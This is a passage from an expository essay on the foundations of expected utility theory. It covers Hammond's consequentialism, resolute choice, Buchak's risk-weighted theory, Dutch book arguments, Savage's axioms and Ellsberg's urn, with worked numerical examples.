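Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, derives Independence without an exploiter or any payments. The economist Peter Hammond models decisions as trees that can contain choices, chance events with known probabilities and points where an unknown state of the world comes to light. He then places conditions on how an agent behaves in all such trees. Two of them do most of the work:

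- *Consistent planning*: the agent carries out the plan it made at the start.
- *Consequentialism*: the agent's choice at any point depends only on the consequences still possible from there.

In the game show, once the coin has landed tails, the contestant can no longer win nothing on heads. By consequentialism, they choose as if there had never been a coin, and take the sure million. By consistent planning, they must have planned to do so before the toss. That plan gives them a 50% chance of $1M, and the alternative plan would have given them a 45% chance of $5M. So they must also choose the 50% chance of $1M when they face these two prospects directly, and the Allais pattern is impossible.

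The final step assumes that the contestant cares only about the overall chances and treats a two-stage gamble like a one-stage gamble with the same chances. If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, Hammond's agent maximises expected utility.

Hammond's result shows which ways of choosing are incompatible with violating Independence, whereas a money pump is meant to show that the violation leaves the agent worse off. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice* criticises Hammond's argument but offers a related one, modelled on Dutch books, for an agent that makes several decisions over time. If a contestant rejected consequentialism and stuck to a plan to keep the 90% chance on tails, neither Hammond's argument nor the pump would apply. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) again considers all finite decision trees,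 together with the smaller trees that remain as events unfold.

### Disappointment and certainty

Hammond's consequentialism does not specify what counts as a consequence. If the contestant would regret passing up a sure million, the description of the outcome has to include that regret. Defenders of Allais's preferences often say that this removes the conflict with Independence, because winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply winning nothing.

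Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1M has a utility of 1 and $5M has a utility of 1.2, and that the disappointment of losing after passing up a sure million has a utility of −1. The 90% chance of $5M then has an expected utility of 1.08 − 0.1 = 0.98, which is less than the 1 from taking the sure $1M. In the other choice, neither option involves passing up a sure million, so the 45% chance of $5M has an expected utility of 0.54, which is more than the 0.5 from a 50% chance of $1M. Both of the contestant's preferences therefore maximise expected utility once the disappointment is counted.

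With these numbers, however, the disappointment has to be severe, because it must be greater than four fifths of the benefit of the first million. It can be milder if the contestant cares less about the extra $4M. For example, if $5M is worth 1.12, a disappointment of just over 0.08 is enough.

The Independence Money Pump also looks different on this description. If the contestant refuses both offers, they have a 5% chance of turning down a sure million on tails and then losing, so the plan's expected utility is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49. Paying the penny has an expected utility of almost 0.54, because the host then never offers the million. The contestant is paying for protection from disappointment, which they couldn't have had for free.

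Yudkowsky considers two forms of the reply. One is that certainty helps people plan. He agrees, but says that this benefit should grow smoothly with confidence instead of jumping at 100%, and the contestant has only a minute to plan. The other is that certainty feels good. He accepts that such feelings can matter, but doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance of another $4M. He also insists that an agent who values certainty in this way must be following a dominated strategy. That goes too far, since the contestant in the calculation above gets something they value for their penny, but it doesn't settle his doubt about whether the feeling is worth so much.

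Gustafsson objects that anyone could explain away any violation by redescribing the outcomes, so he restricts which differences between outcomes may count. We can check whether disappointment is the real explanation by supposing that the prizes go to a charity and the contestant will never learn what it received. Someone who still has both preferences can't explain them by the disappointment of losing. They must either point to another difference between the outcomes or accept that their preferences violate Independence.

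### Continuity

The theorem also needs Continuity, which rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in probability can make up for them. In the version *Money-Pump Arguments* uses, if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. For this person, no gamble between two bars and death is better than one bar for certain, which violates Continuity.

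Suppose they would also pay ten cents to have two bars instead of one. By Transitivity, they prefer two bars minus ten cents to any gamble between two bars and death. So if they hold such a gamble, they will pay ten cents to remove the risk, whether the chance of death is one in a million or one in a trillion.

The opposite kind of violation gives a seller an even better deal. Suppose someone prefers any chance of eternal life, however small, to keeping $10. A seller can charge that person $10 and make the chance of having to deliver anything as small as the seller likes, such as one in a trillion.

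Gustafsson's argument for Continuity also relies on the other three axioms. If an agent is indifferent between Y and some mixture of X and Z, strong Independence and Transitivity imply that mixtures with slightly more X are better than Y and mixtures with slightly less X are worse, so Continuity holds. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, which leaves only the cases where every mixture is worse than Y or every mixture is better.

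Neither case is a true money pump, because the agent gets something in return for the payment. The candy lover avoids a risk of death, and the other buyer gains a chance of eternal life. Gustafsson therefore needs a stronger principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be a soured version of what you could have kept. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle that it is irrational to pay for what you could certainly have kept for free.

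No series of trades could close this gap in every case. Under a rule called Stochastic Leximin, an agent compares two prospects by their chances of the worst outcome and prefers the one with the smaller chance. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the next worst outcome, and so on. If the agent's ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, its preferences over prospects under this rule satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. Those preferences violate Continuity, yet no money pump can force the agent into a sure loss.

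Someone might defend such preferences by saying that death is infinitely worse than missing a candy bar. Gustafsson replies that a person who thought so should pay any finite amount for any reduction in the risk, which seems fanatical. But he allows that an infinite difference in value might justify this, so his argument works only for agents that have no infinite differences in their preferences, or none that rationality allows. People cross busy roads to buy candy, so few refuse every chance of death for a small treat, but that doesn't show that it would be irrational to stay at home to avoid the risk.

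## Does a rational agent stick to its plan?

In the Independence Money Pump, the contestant pays a penny only because they expect to accept the host's second offer. This prediction assumes decision-tree separability, which requires them to ignore what would have happened on heads once the coin has landed tails. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this principle in its arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and its argument for Continuity builds on those three. Rejecting separability therefore puts the whole case for expected utility in doubt.

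### Three contestants in one game

Suppose three contestants play that game, in which anyone who pays the penny before the toss won't be offered a sure $1M after tails. All three prefer a sure $1M to a 90% chance of $5M, but prefer a 45% chance of $5M to a 50% chance of $1M.

| Contestant | First offer | After tails | Prospect before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses | Exchanges | 50% chance of $1M |
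| Sophisticated | Pays the penny | Gets no offer | 45% chance of $5M, less a penny |
| Resolute | Refuses | Refuses | 45% chance of $5M |

The resolute contestant picks the best overall plan at the start, carries it out, and ends up with the prospect that all three like best. The resolute contestant still violates Independence, because they would take the million if the host offered the same two options without a coin toss.

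The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* sets out the conditions McClennen used to compare ways of choosing. The naive contestant breaks dynamic consistency because they abandon their plan. The sophisticated contestant follows their plan, but it isn't the plan they would choose if they could settle everything with a single move at the start. The resolute contestant gives up only separability.

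Foresight isn't enough to protect someone who violates Independence. Critics of Independence sometimes claim that it is, since a sophisticated agent never abandons a plan, but the sophisticated contestant plans to pay for something they could have kept for free.

Resolute choice is harder to defend when an agent's tastes change. Lotito describes Hammond's example of someone deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop, but once addicted they would prefer to continue. A sophisticated person never starts, while a resolute person starts and then stops as planned, even though by then they want to continue. The contestant's case differs because their ranking of the prizes never changes.

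### Risks already borne

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) defends a similar way of choosing. As Lotito explains, Machina holds that a risk the agent has already run is gone in the sense that the agent has consumed it, but it still matters to what the agent should do next.

Suppose a parent has one car to give away and two children who want it. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the car, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin picks the daughter. The son points out that the parent still prefers tossing a coin to handing over the car, and asks for another toss. The parent can reply that he has had his chance. (A defender of Independence can say that a car given after a fair toss is a different outcome from a car given without one.)

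Machina proposes that an agent keep evaluating the whole original gamble, including the branches that chance has ruled out. The first contestant's scoring rule replaces each probability p with w(p) = p/(2 − p). After tails, a contestant who ignores heads compares 1.000 for the sure million with 0.982 for the gamble, and exchanges the gamble for the million. Machina's contestant still counts the 50% chance of nothing that they faced before the toss, so they compare 0.333 for the million with 0.348 for the gamble, and keep the gamble. This takes no willpower, because they rank the two plans as they did at the start.

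Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, found that if such an agent's preferences are smooth enough, they come arbitrarily close to expected utility after a sufficiently unlikely event.

Under the scoring rule, a contestant who has faced no earlier risk needs at least a 90.9% chance of $5M to give up a sure million. If they have just survived an even chance of getting nothing, they need 87.0%. If they had only one chance in a thousand of getting this far, and would otherwise have got nothing, they need 83.3%, and they treat $5M almost exactly as if it had 1.2 times the utility of $1M. But if the other 999 chances would each have paid $1M, they need about 95.2%. The contestant comes to behave like an expected utility maximiser, but their utilities depend on what they would have received if they hadn't got this far.

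Anyone's life so far is a very unlikely series of events, so someone who took every past risk into account might come close to maximising expected utility in each new choice. To avoid this, Machina's agent would need a reason to count only the risks from some later point, such as the beginning of the game show, and different starting points can lead to different choices.

Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version is compatible with rejecting expected utility.

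### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Resolute choice lets an agent act on preferences that violate Independence, but it doesn't explain why anyone should have them. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) offers an explanation. In Buchak's theory, an agent has utilities and probabilities, and also a risk function r, which determines how much weight it gives to a chance of doing better. For the three prizes on the game show, the value of a prospect is:

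u($0) + r(chance of at least $1M) × [u($1M) − u($0)] + r(chance of $5M) × [u($5M) − u($1M)]

The contestant's scoring rule is this formula with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 and risk function w. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports this kind of freedom with the example of the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. It can take 40 cookies for certain, or toss a fair coin to get either 100 or none. Both choices seem rational, since it isn't clear which serves a desire for cookies better. If utility is the number of cookies, the coin toss has an expected utility of 50, which is more than 40. With w as the risk function, the toss is worth only about 33, so the monster takes the 40 cookies.

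An expected utility theorist can also allow the monster to keep its 40 cookies by using a utility function that rises less with each additional cookie. But that function no longer measures how much the monster wants each cookie.

Buchak's formula ranks whole prospects, so it doesn't determine what to do partway through a decision tree. A sophisticated contestant who uses it still pays the penny. To avoid the money pump, they must also be resolute or take past risks into account, as Machina does.

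### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what happens when a resolute agent reaches a point where it would rather abandon its plan. He considers several answers and rejects them all as defences against money-pump arguments.

One answer is that the contestant turns down the million while still preferring it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because that preference already reflects everything the contestant cares about. Once the coin has landed tails, the alternative to following the plan is a sure million, which the contestant prefers, so the plan's advantage over having no plan is no reason to follow it.

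*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* responds with a dilemma about what the agent's ends are:

- Suppose that prospects are among its ends, so that the contestant values a safe prospect for its own sake. Then taking the million after tails serves the ends they have at that point. But we can no longer show that paying the penny was irrational. Someone who valued safety enough could even rationally choose a safe option that turned out worse in every case.
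- Suppose that only outcomes are ends. Paying the penny is then a clear failure, because it leaves the contestant poorer whatever happens. But preferring the sure million to the 90% chance is now just one acceptable way of pursuing money, so there is nothing irrational in acting against it.

In neither case must the contestant adopt preferences that satisfy Independence.

Gustafsson could reply that he doesn't derive his principles from the agent's ends. He treats not paying for what one could have kept for free as a requirement of rationality in its own right. Someone who finds this requirement obvious, and finds it equally obvious that one should act on one's preferences, can accept both. But then the argument no longer shows that the contestant fails by their own standards, and showing such a failure is what makes money pumps persuasive to many people.

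The dilemma also doesn't help the job candidate with circular preferences, so this defence protects violations of Independence but not cycles. To keep contract A for free in the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate must turn down contract C at the last offer, although they prefer C and no risk is involved. Turning it down goes against a preference between outcomes, which *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* itself regards as irrational.

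A second answer is that adopting the plan changes the contestant's preferences, so that after tails they want to keep the gamble. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, this counts against the original ones. Also, if the contestant can change their preferences at will, the decision tree should include this as a separate option at the start, and we can then imagine a game in which making the change costs more than it is worth. These objections do not apply to Machina's contestant, who ranks whole gambles from the beginning and never changes that ranking.

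Alternatively, adopting the plan might make the contestant unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since someone who will certainly refuse an offer is still able to accept it. If the contestant can make acceptance impossible, that is also an extra option, and it may have a price. A defender has little reply to this, because a contestant who makes acceptance impossible is playing a different game from the original one.

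Finally, the contestant may care about sticking to the plan, and so may prefer keeping the gamble as planned to taking the million and breaking the plan. Gustafsson objects that a past decision is no reason to do anything once the reasons for it no longer apply. He also thinks it is irrational to care about avoiding being money-pumped for its own sake. By the time the agent could end up with a soured version of something it once held, it has already lost the chance to keep the original, and that loss is a sunk cost.

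Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what people may rationally want, which a purely formal theory of decision would not do. A defender can reject the restriction. But if the outcome includes keeping to the plan, the contestant's preferences may no longer violate Independence, as when it includes disappointment. This defence makes the contestant's behaviour rational but removes the objection to the axiom.

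Gustafsson separately considers agents that keep to a plan only when they don't prefer to abandon it, much like the traveller who refuses anything worse than an option already turned down. This policy wouldn't help the contestant, who prefers to abandon the plan and take the million.

### Maximising long-run growth

Some critics of Independence appeal to ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time. Suppose each toss of a fair coin raises the agent's stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%. If the agent stakes all its wealth every time, its expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one win and one loss multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long series it will almost certainly lose nearly everything. The long-run growth rate is highest, at about 0.6% per toss, when the agent stakes a quarter of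 its wealth each time.

The critics point out that the best strategy depends on whether gains and losses multiply or add up. They conclude that an agent that follows the best strategy has no fixed utility function and so violates Independence. They also conclude that it avoids exploitation because it resolutely follows a strategy for the whole series.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because maximising the growth rate in the coin example means maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth. The logarithm is a single utility function, so the agent satisfies Independence. This utility function also explains why the agent is nearly neutral about small risks that merely add up. For someone with $100,000, an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 raises the expected logarithm by 0.000249, compared with 0.000250 if utility were proportional to money.

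No utility function fits both of the contestant's choices on the game show, so a growth maximiser of this kind can't make both. It also doesn't need to be resolute, because its original strategy still looks best to it halfway through the series.

An agent might instead use logarithms whenever gains multiply and plain averages whenever they add, even for large stakes. It could then rank the same two distributions of final wealth differently depending on how they came about. That would violate a different assumption, that only final outcomes and their probabilities matter.

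### Choosing a whole policy in advance

A resolute agent makes a plan and later sticks to it. An "updateless" agent instead works out at every point which policy would have been best before it observed anything, and does what that policy requires. A policy assigns an action to everything the agent might observe.

Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows the appeal of this approach. A driver will take a hitchhiker stranded in the desert to town only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay $100 on arrival. The hitchhiker values their life at $1M but, once safe, would see no reason to pay. The driver predicts this and leaves. To avoid being left behind, the hitchhiker would pay up to $999,900 for a device that forced them to pay the driver. An agent that acted on the best policy would not need the device. The hitchhiker's preferences can satisfy all four axioms, so the problem comes from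 choosing based only on future outcomes. This isn't a money pump, though, because the hitchhiker can't get to town just by turning down offers.

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't by itself violate Independence, although it can appear to. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1M, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays, so it seems to prefer a gamble that includes losing $50 even though it prefers keeping $50 to losing it. But Independence applies only when both options are mixed with the same third prospect, and here the prospects on heads differ, because a policy of paying brings $1M and a policy of refusing brings nothing. The agent can rank these policies by expected utility.

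But it doesn't have to. To avoid loss, an agent that chooses once needs only a policy that no other available policy dominates. It can find one by taking the top policy in any ranking that always places a dominated policy below the one that dominates it. The game show contestant has three policies: paying the penny, refusing both offers, and exchanging on tails. Refusing both dominates paying the penny, but neither refusing both nor exchanging on tails dominates the other. The contestant's scoring rule picks refusing both. No later offer can exploit the contestant, because this policy already covers their response to every offer in the game.

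To get expected utility, we would also have to assume that the best action on tails doesn't depend on what would have happened on heads. This is separability again, applied to the ranking of policies, and an agent can avoid loss without satisfying it.

An observer who watched only this game might not notice the violation, because refusing both offers also maximises expected utility for someone who values $5M enough. The violation appears only when we compare these refusals with what the contestant would choose without the coin toss, and an agent that chooses one policy for its whole life may never face that choice. The choice still matters under Gustafsson's principle that preferences must avoid irrationality in every possible situation.

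Even without that principle, an agent that judges whole policies may come close to maximising an average when it faces many small risks. Suppose each extra dollar adds the same utility and the agent uses w as its risk function. It values a single even chance of $3 at only $1, although the average payoff is $1.50. But it values a policy of taking 100 such gambles, each with its own coin toss, at about $144, or $1.44 per gamble, because the total rarely strays far from $150. This effect requires small, numerous and independent gambles, so it does little to change how a contestant should treat one chance at $5M.

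## Deriving probabilities from betting prices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, as on the game show, where the host announces every chance before the contestant chooses. It can't explain why an agent should use probabilities when nobody announces them, such as the chance that a restaurant will fail within a year or that its kitchen has run out of mushrooms. That requires a different argument, which starts from how the agent bets or chooses and shows that an agent that avoids needless losses acts as if it had probabilities.

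### Weights on the two sides of a coin

Suppose an agent values a gamble by multiplying the value of each result by a weight and adding up. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. Someone offers to take one apple and give back 0.8 apples if a coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. If every apple is worth the same to the agent, it values the offer at

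(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 1.04 apples

and so gives up a whole apple for 0.8 apples, whichever way the coin lands.

Weights that sum to less than one lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent's weights for heads, tails and anything else sum to 0.9, and someone offers 1.1 apples, whatever happens, for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.99 apples, refuses it and misses a certain gain. Only weights that sum to exactly one avoid both mistakes.

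The example assumes that each event has a fixed weight, but the game show contestant's scoring rule gives the better side of a fair coin a weight of 1/3 and the worse side 2/3, whichever side is better. These weights always sum to one, so the contestant values 0.8 apples on both sides at 0.8 apples. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the example presupposes an earlier proof that agents should multiply utilities by weights at all.

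### The Dutch book theorem

Betting prices give a more general version of the argument. A ticket on an event pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent names a price for each ticket and will buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that together lose the agent money whatever happens.

Ramsey remarked in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, identified degrees of belief with betting prices, and called them *coherent* if no Dutch book is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent whose prices break one of these rules.

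- No ticket has a negative price.
- A ticket on something certain costs exactly $1.
- If two events can't both happen, a ticket on "one or the other" costs as much as the two single tickets together.

An agent that breaks the first rule pays someone to take a ticket and may then owe that person $1 as well. If it breaks the second rule by pricing a ticket on an event that is sure to happen at 90 cents, the bookmaker buys the ticket and collects $1. If the price is $1.10, the bookmaker sells the agent the ticket, pays out $1 and keeps the other 10 cents.

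For the third rule, suppose the kitchen has run out of exactly one of onion, pineapple and mushroom. A diner prices a ticket on onion at $0.30, one on pineapple at $0.40, and one on "onion or pineapple" at $0.60. The bookmaker sells the diner the two single tickets and buys the combined one, so the diner has paid $0.70 and received $0.60.

| Missing topping | Prices | Diner's single tickets | Combined ticket the diner sold | Total |
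|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | −$0.10 | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.10 |
| Pineapple | −$0.10 | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.10 |
| Mushroom | −$0.10 | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

The general proof has the same form. Let *a* and *b* be the prices of the single tickets and *c* the price of the combined one. The payouts always cancel, so the diner's net gain is *c* − *a* − *b*. If *c* is less than *a* + *b*, the diner is sure to lose. If *c* is greater, the bookmaker reverses all three bets and the diner again loses. So the diner avoids a sure loss only if *c* = *a* + *b*.

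Together with the second rule, this means the prices of an event and its opposite must sum to $1, so prices of $0.60 and $0.70 on the two sides of a coin are incoherent.

The theorem gives the agent a reason to obey these rules only if obeying them offers protection. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the laws of probability guarantees a loss. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* notes that this follows from expected values. If we treat the agent's prices as probabilities, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite set of them. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so no such set can exist.

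The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that if a bookmaker reverses every bet in a Dutch book, the agent is sure to gain, so incoherent prices make sure gains possible as well as sure losses. Hájek removes this symmetry by supposing that agents also accept bets that are better than fair. An agent that prices heads and tails at 50 cents each can then make a sure gain by buying both tickets for 45 cents each. Coherent agents can therefore also make sure gains, but only incoherent agents are open to sure losses.

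A person can be open to a sure loss without being unreasonable. Someone who doesn't know that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem might price a ticket on it at 90 cents. The theorem is a necessary truth, so a bookmaker who buys the ticket is certain to make 10 cents. But 90 cents may fit the person's evidence better than $1 would. The second rule therefore makes most sense for an idealised agent that never overlooks a logical or mathematical truth.

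An agent can avoid losing money by refusing to bet, so many philosophers don't rest the argument on that threat. Ramsey thought the deeper problem was that the agent's choices would depend on how someone presented the options. The diner above values a payout on onion or pineapple at $0.70 when it comes as two tickets but $0.60 when it comes as one. This version of the argument still assumes that the diner values two tickets together at the sum of their separate prices.

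### One price for buying and selling

An agent that sells a ticket on rain for $0.40 gains $0.40 if it stays dry and loses $0.60 if it rains. Buying a ticket on dry weather for $0.60 has the same results. So an agent that will buy or sell a ticket on rain at a single price is already committed to prices for rain and dry weather that sum to $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the argument thus presupposes a significant part of what it is meant to prove.

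Without this premise, the agent may buy at one price and sell only at a higher one. Suppose the diner will pay up to $0.20 for a ticket on any one of the three toppings, but won't sell one for less than $0.50. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the diner, because none of the diner's bets has a negative expected value if each topping has a probability of one third. In general, an agent with separate buying and selling prices avoids sure loss exactly when at least one probability assignment puts each event's probability between the agent's two prices for that event.

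Usually many assignments do, and theorists of *imprecise probability* represent the agent's opinion by the whole set. The diner's set contains every assignment that gives each topping a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. The probability that the kitchen is out of onion or pineapple then lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The diner should therefore pay up to $0.50 for the combined ticket, but only up to $0.20 for a ticket on either topping alone. Buying the combined ticket for $0.50 has the same results as selling a mushroom ticket for $0.50. Every assignment in the set is additive, but the buying prices are not, because the prices of the two single tickets add up to only $0.40.

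The two prices can differ even when a person's opinion is precise. A seller collects money now and may pay later, whereas a buyer pays now and may collect later, so the delay alone can make selling more attractive than buying at the same price. Limited wealth can instead push the lowest selling price above the highest buying price. Someone with $100 and logarithmic utility who is certain that a coin is fair will pay at most $38.20 for a ticket that wins $100 on heads, and won't sell one for less than $61.80.

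### Adding up bets

The proof of additivity also assumes that an agent willing to make each of several bets is willing to make all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He would stake $2 on either of two bets for the chance to buy a newspaper, but not on both, because he might have to walk home. The price he puts on one bet depends on whether he has already made the other, so a bookmaker can't add the two prices to find what he would pay for both.

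Small stakes reduce the problem. The person with $100 and logarithmic utility would pay 49.9 cents for a $1 ticket on heads, which almost matches their probability of heads. But Ramsey noted that people may be reluctant "to bother with trifles". Another way is to let winners receive extra chances at a fixed prize. An agent that obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms values every extra percentage point of chance equally, so it can add up such bets. This works only if some known chances are available, as in the axioms of Anscombe and Aumann.

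One framework for imprecise probability starts from the gambles an agent finds acceptable. It requires that any positive multiple of an acceptable gamble is acceptable, and that the sum of two acceptable gambles is too. Wheeler (2025), in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*, points out that these requirements assume linear utility and so lead to wrong valuations of investments that compound. Wheeler's approach changes the rule for adding gambles.

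The coin that raises a stake by 50% or cuts it by 40% has an average return of 5% per round. After two rounds, a safe investment that always grows by 5% turns $100 into $110.25. The coin turns $100 into $225, $90, $90 or $36 with equal probability, so it does worse than the safe investment in three cases out of four.

Wheeler therefore replaces the sum of two returns *f* and *g* with their compound return:

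*f* ⊕ *g* = (1 + *f*)(1 + *g*) − 1

Returns of 10% and 20% then combine to 32% instead of 30%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, because log(1 + (*f* ⊕ *g*)) = log(1 + *f*) + log(1 + *g*). The usual geometry of acceptable gambles therefore still works, with logarithms of growth in place of money. If the agent has a probability for each outcome, it accepts a gamble when the expected logarithm is at least zero. For the coin, the expected logarithm is about −0.053, so the agent refuses to stake everything on it.

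This changes how the agent values money but not the laws of probability. It also doesn't guarantee a single probability assignment. Wheeler states a theorem that one linear function separates the acceptable gambles from the rest, but the listed axioms don't imply this. An agent that accepts only gambles that can't lose satisfies all the axioms, yet no single probability assignment picks out exactly those gambles. Representing such an agent again requires a set of probability assignments.

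### Informed bookmakers and bets that change the odds

A bookmaker needs to know only the agent's prices to make a Dutch book. As with money pumps, losing to someone with more information, such as which horse will win, is not a sign of irrationality.

An agent that might be dealing with an insider should treat an offer to bet as evidence. For this reason, Yudkowsky warns that it is unwise to buy and sell at the same price in real life. Suppose an agent gives a horse an even chance of winning and trades tickets that pay $1 if it wins. One customer in five knows the result, and the others buy or sell at random. If a customer asks to buy a ticket, the horse's chance of winning rises to 60%, and if a customer asks to sell one, it falls to 40%. The agent should therefore sell tickets for at least 60 cents and buy them for at most 40.

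Betting can also affect the event. Suppose an athlete has a 50% chance of winning a race, which rises to 60% if they stand to make money by winning and falls to 40% if they stand to lose money by winning. Ignoring the cost of effort, the athlete would buy a $100 ticket on their own victory for up to $60 and would sell one for as little as $40. A bookmaker who sells them a ticket at $60 and buys one from them at $40 makes $20 for certain, although each price is reasonable on its own. An athlete who expects both offers should turn them down, because the prices are based on chances of 60% and 40%, which can't both be right.

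Economists call such cases *moral hazard*. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) discusses a manager whose actions affect a company's profits. The manager's probabilities depend on the chosen action, which breaks Savage's axioms if nothing else changes. But effort is unpleasant, so the manager's utilities may depend on the action too. In special cases the two effects cancel, and the manager's choices look like those of someone who can't influence profits.

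### Savage's route without a bookmaker

Savage's 1954 theorem avoids betting prices and derives utilities and probabilities together. Its basic objects are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, state the axioms for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. In words, they are:

1. The agent's preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
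2. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, the preference between them doesn't depend on what that outcome is. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
3. Replacing an outcome with a better one in some event improves the act, unless the agent treats the event as impossible.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
5. The agent prefers some outcome to another.
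6. If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the world into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them wouldn't reverse the preference.

In *The sure-thing principle* (online edition 2012), Savage motivates the second axiom with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it now, without knowing who will win. The reasoning assumes that the purchase doesn't affect the election, and that what he should do if the Republican wins doesn't depend on what he would have got if the Democrat had won.

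Probabilities come from the agent's preferences about which events to bet on. If it would rather win a prize in event A than in event B, it regards A as more likely. By the sure-thing principle, this ranking stays the same if both bets also pay the prize in a third event that can't occur together with A or B. This is why the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

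The agent can then measure the probability of any event by comparing it with a series of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the agent regards these as equally likely. If it would rather bet on rain than on 300 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 301 of them than on rain, its probability for rain lies between 0.293 and 0.294. More tosses narrow the range further.

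Once every event has a probability, Savage's proof derives utilities the same way von Neumann and Morgenstern's does. The theorem is that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability for each event and utilities that are unique apart from their zero point and unit. Abdellaoui and Wakker consider this derivation roundabout and give a direct proof instead. They also weaken Savage's sixth axiom, which requires infinitely many states, so their version covers simple cases that his excludes, such as bets on a fair die with only two possible prizes.

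Savage's agent doesn't need to value money linearly or quote prices, but it must rank every conceivable act, even an impossible one such as an act that gives it a dry picnic in a thunderstorm. The sure-thing principle plays the same role for events as Independence does for known chances, so a money-pump argument for it still needs decision-tree separability.

### When value depends on the event

Suppose a homeowner believes there is a 1% chance of a fire this year. A dollar would be worth twice as much to them after a fire as it is now, so they would pay almost $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a fire. An observer who assumed that money is always worth the same to the homeowner would conclude that they put the chance of fire at nearly 2%.

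Savage's axioms exclude some preferences of this kind, but Baccelli gives a short proof that they can't exclude them all. Let pᵢ be the probability of state i in Savage's theorem, and let u(xᵢ) be the utility of the outcome there. For any other positive probabilities qᵢ,

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) = Σ qᵢ [(pᵢ/qᵢ) u(xᵢ)]

The right-hand side uses different probabilities but offsets the change by rescaling utility in each state, so it ranks every act the same way. For example, suppose an agent's choices fit a probability of 1/3 for rain and 2/3 for dry weather. The same choices also fit a probability of 1/2 for each, if outcomes matter half as much to the agent in rain as in dry weather.

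The probability in Savage's theorem is therefore unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. No choice between acts can test this assumption. Even a price of zero may not mean that the person assigns the event a probability of zero. A person with no heirs might pay nothing for a ticket that pays only if they die tonight, even though they think they could die tonight.

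Baccelli points out that this problem affects inferences about tastes less than inferences about beliefs. Within any state to which the agent isn't wholly indifferent, rescaling preserves the order of the outcomes and the order of the differences between them. The Dutch book theorem also still holds, so the homeowner's prices for fire and no fire must sum to $1, but those prices need not match the homeowner's beliefs.

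The difference matters to a statistician who reports a probability as a judgement about the world, but never to an agent that only has to choose between acts. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Savage had hoped to provide a subjectivist basis for statistical inference.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that tests whether people should have a probability for every event. It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the person can choose between these bets, restated here with a prize of $90:

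| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $90 | $90 |

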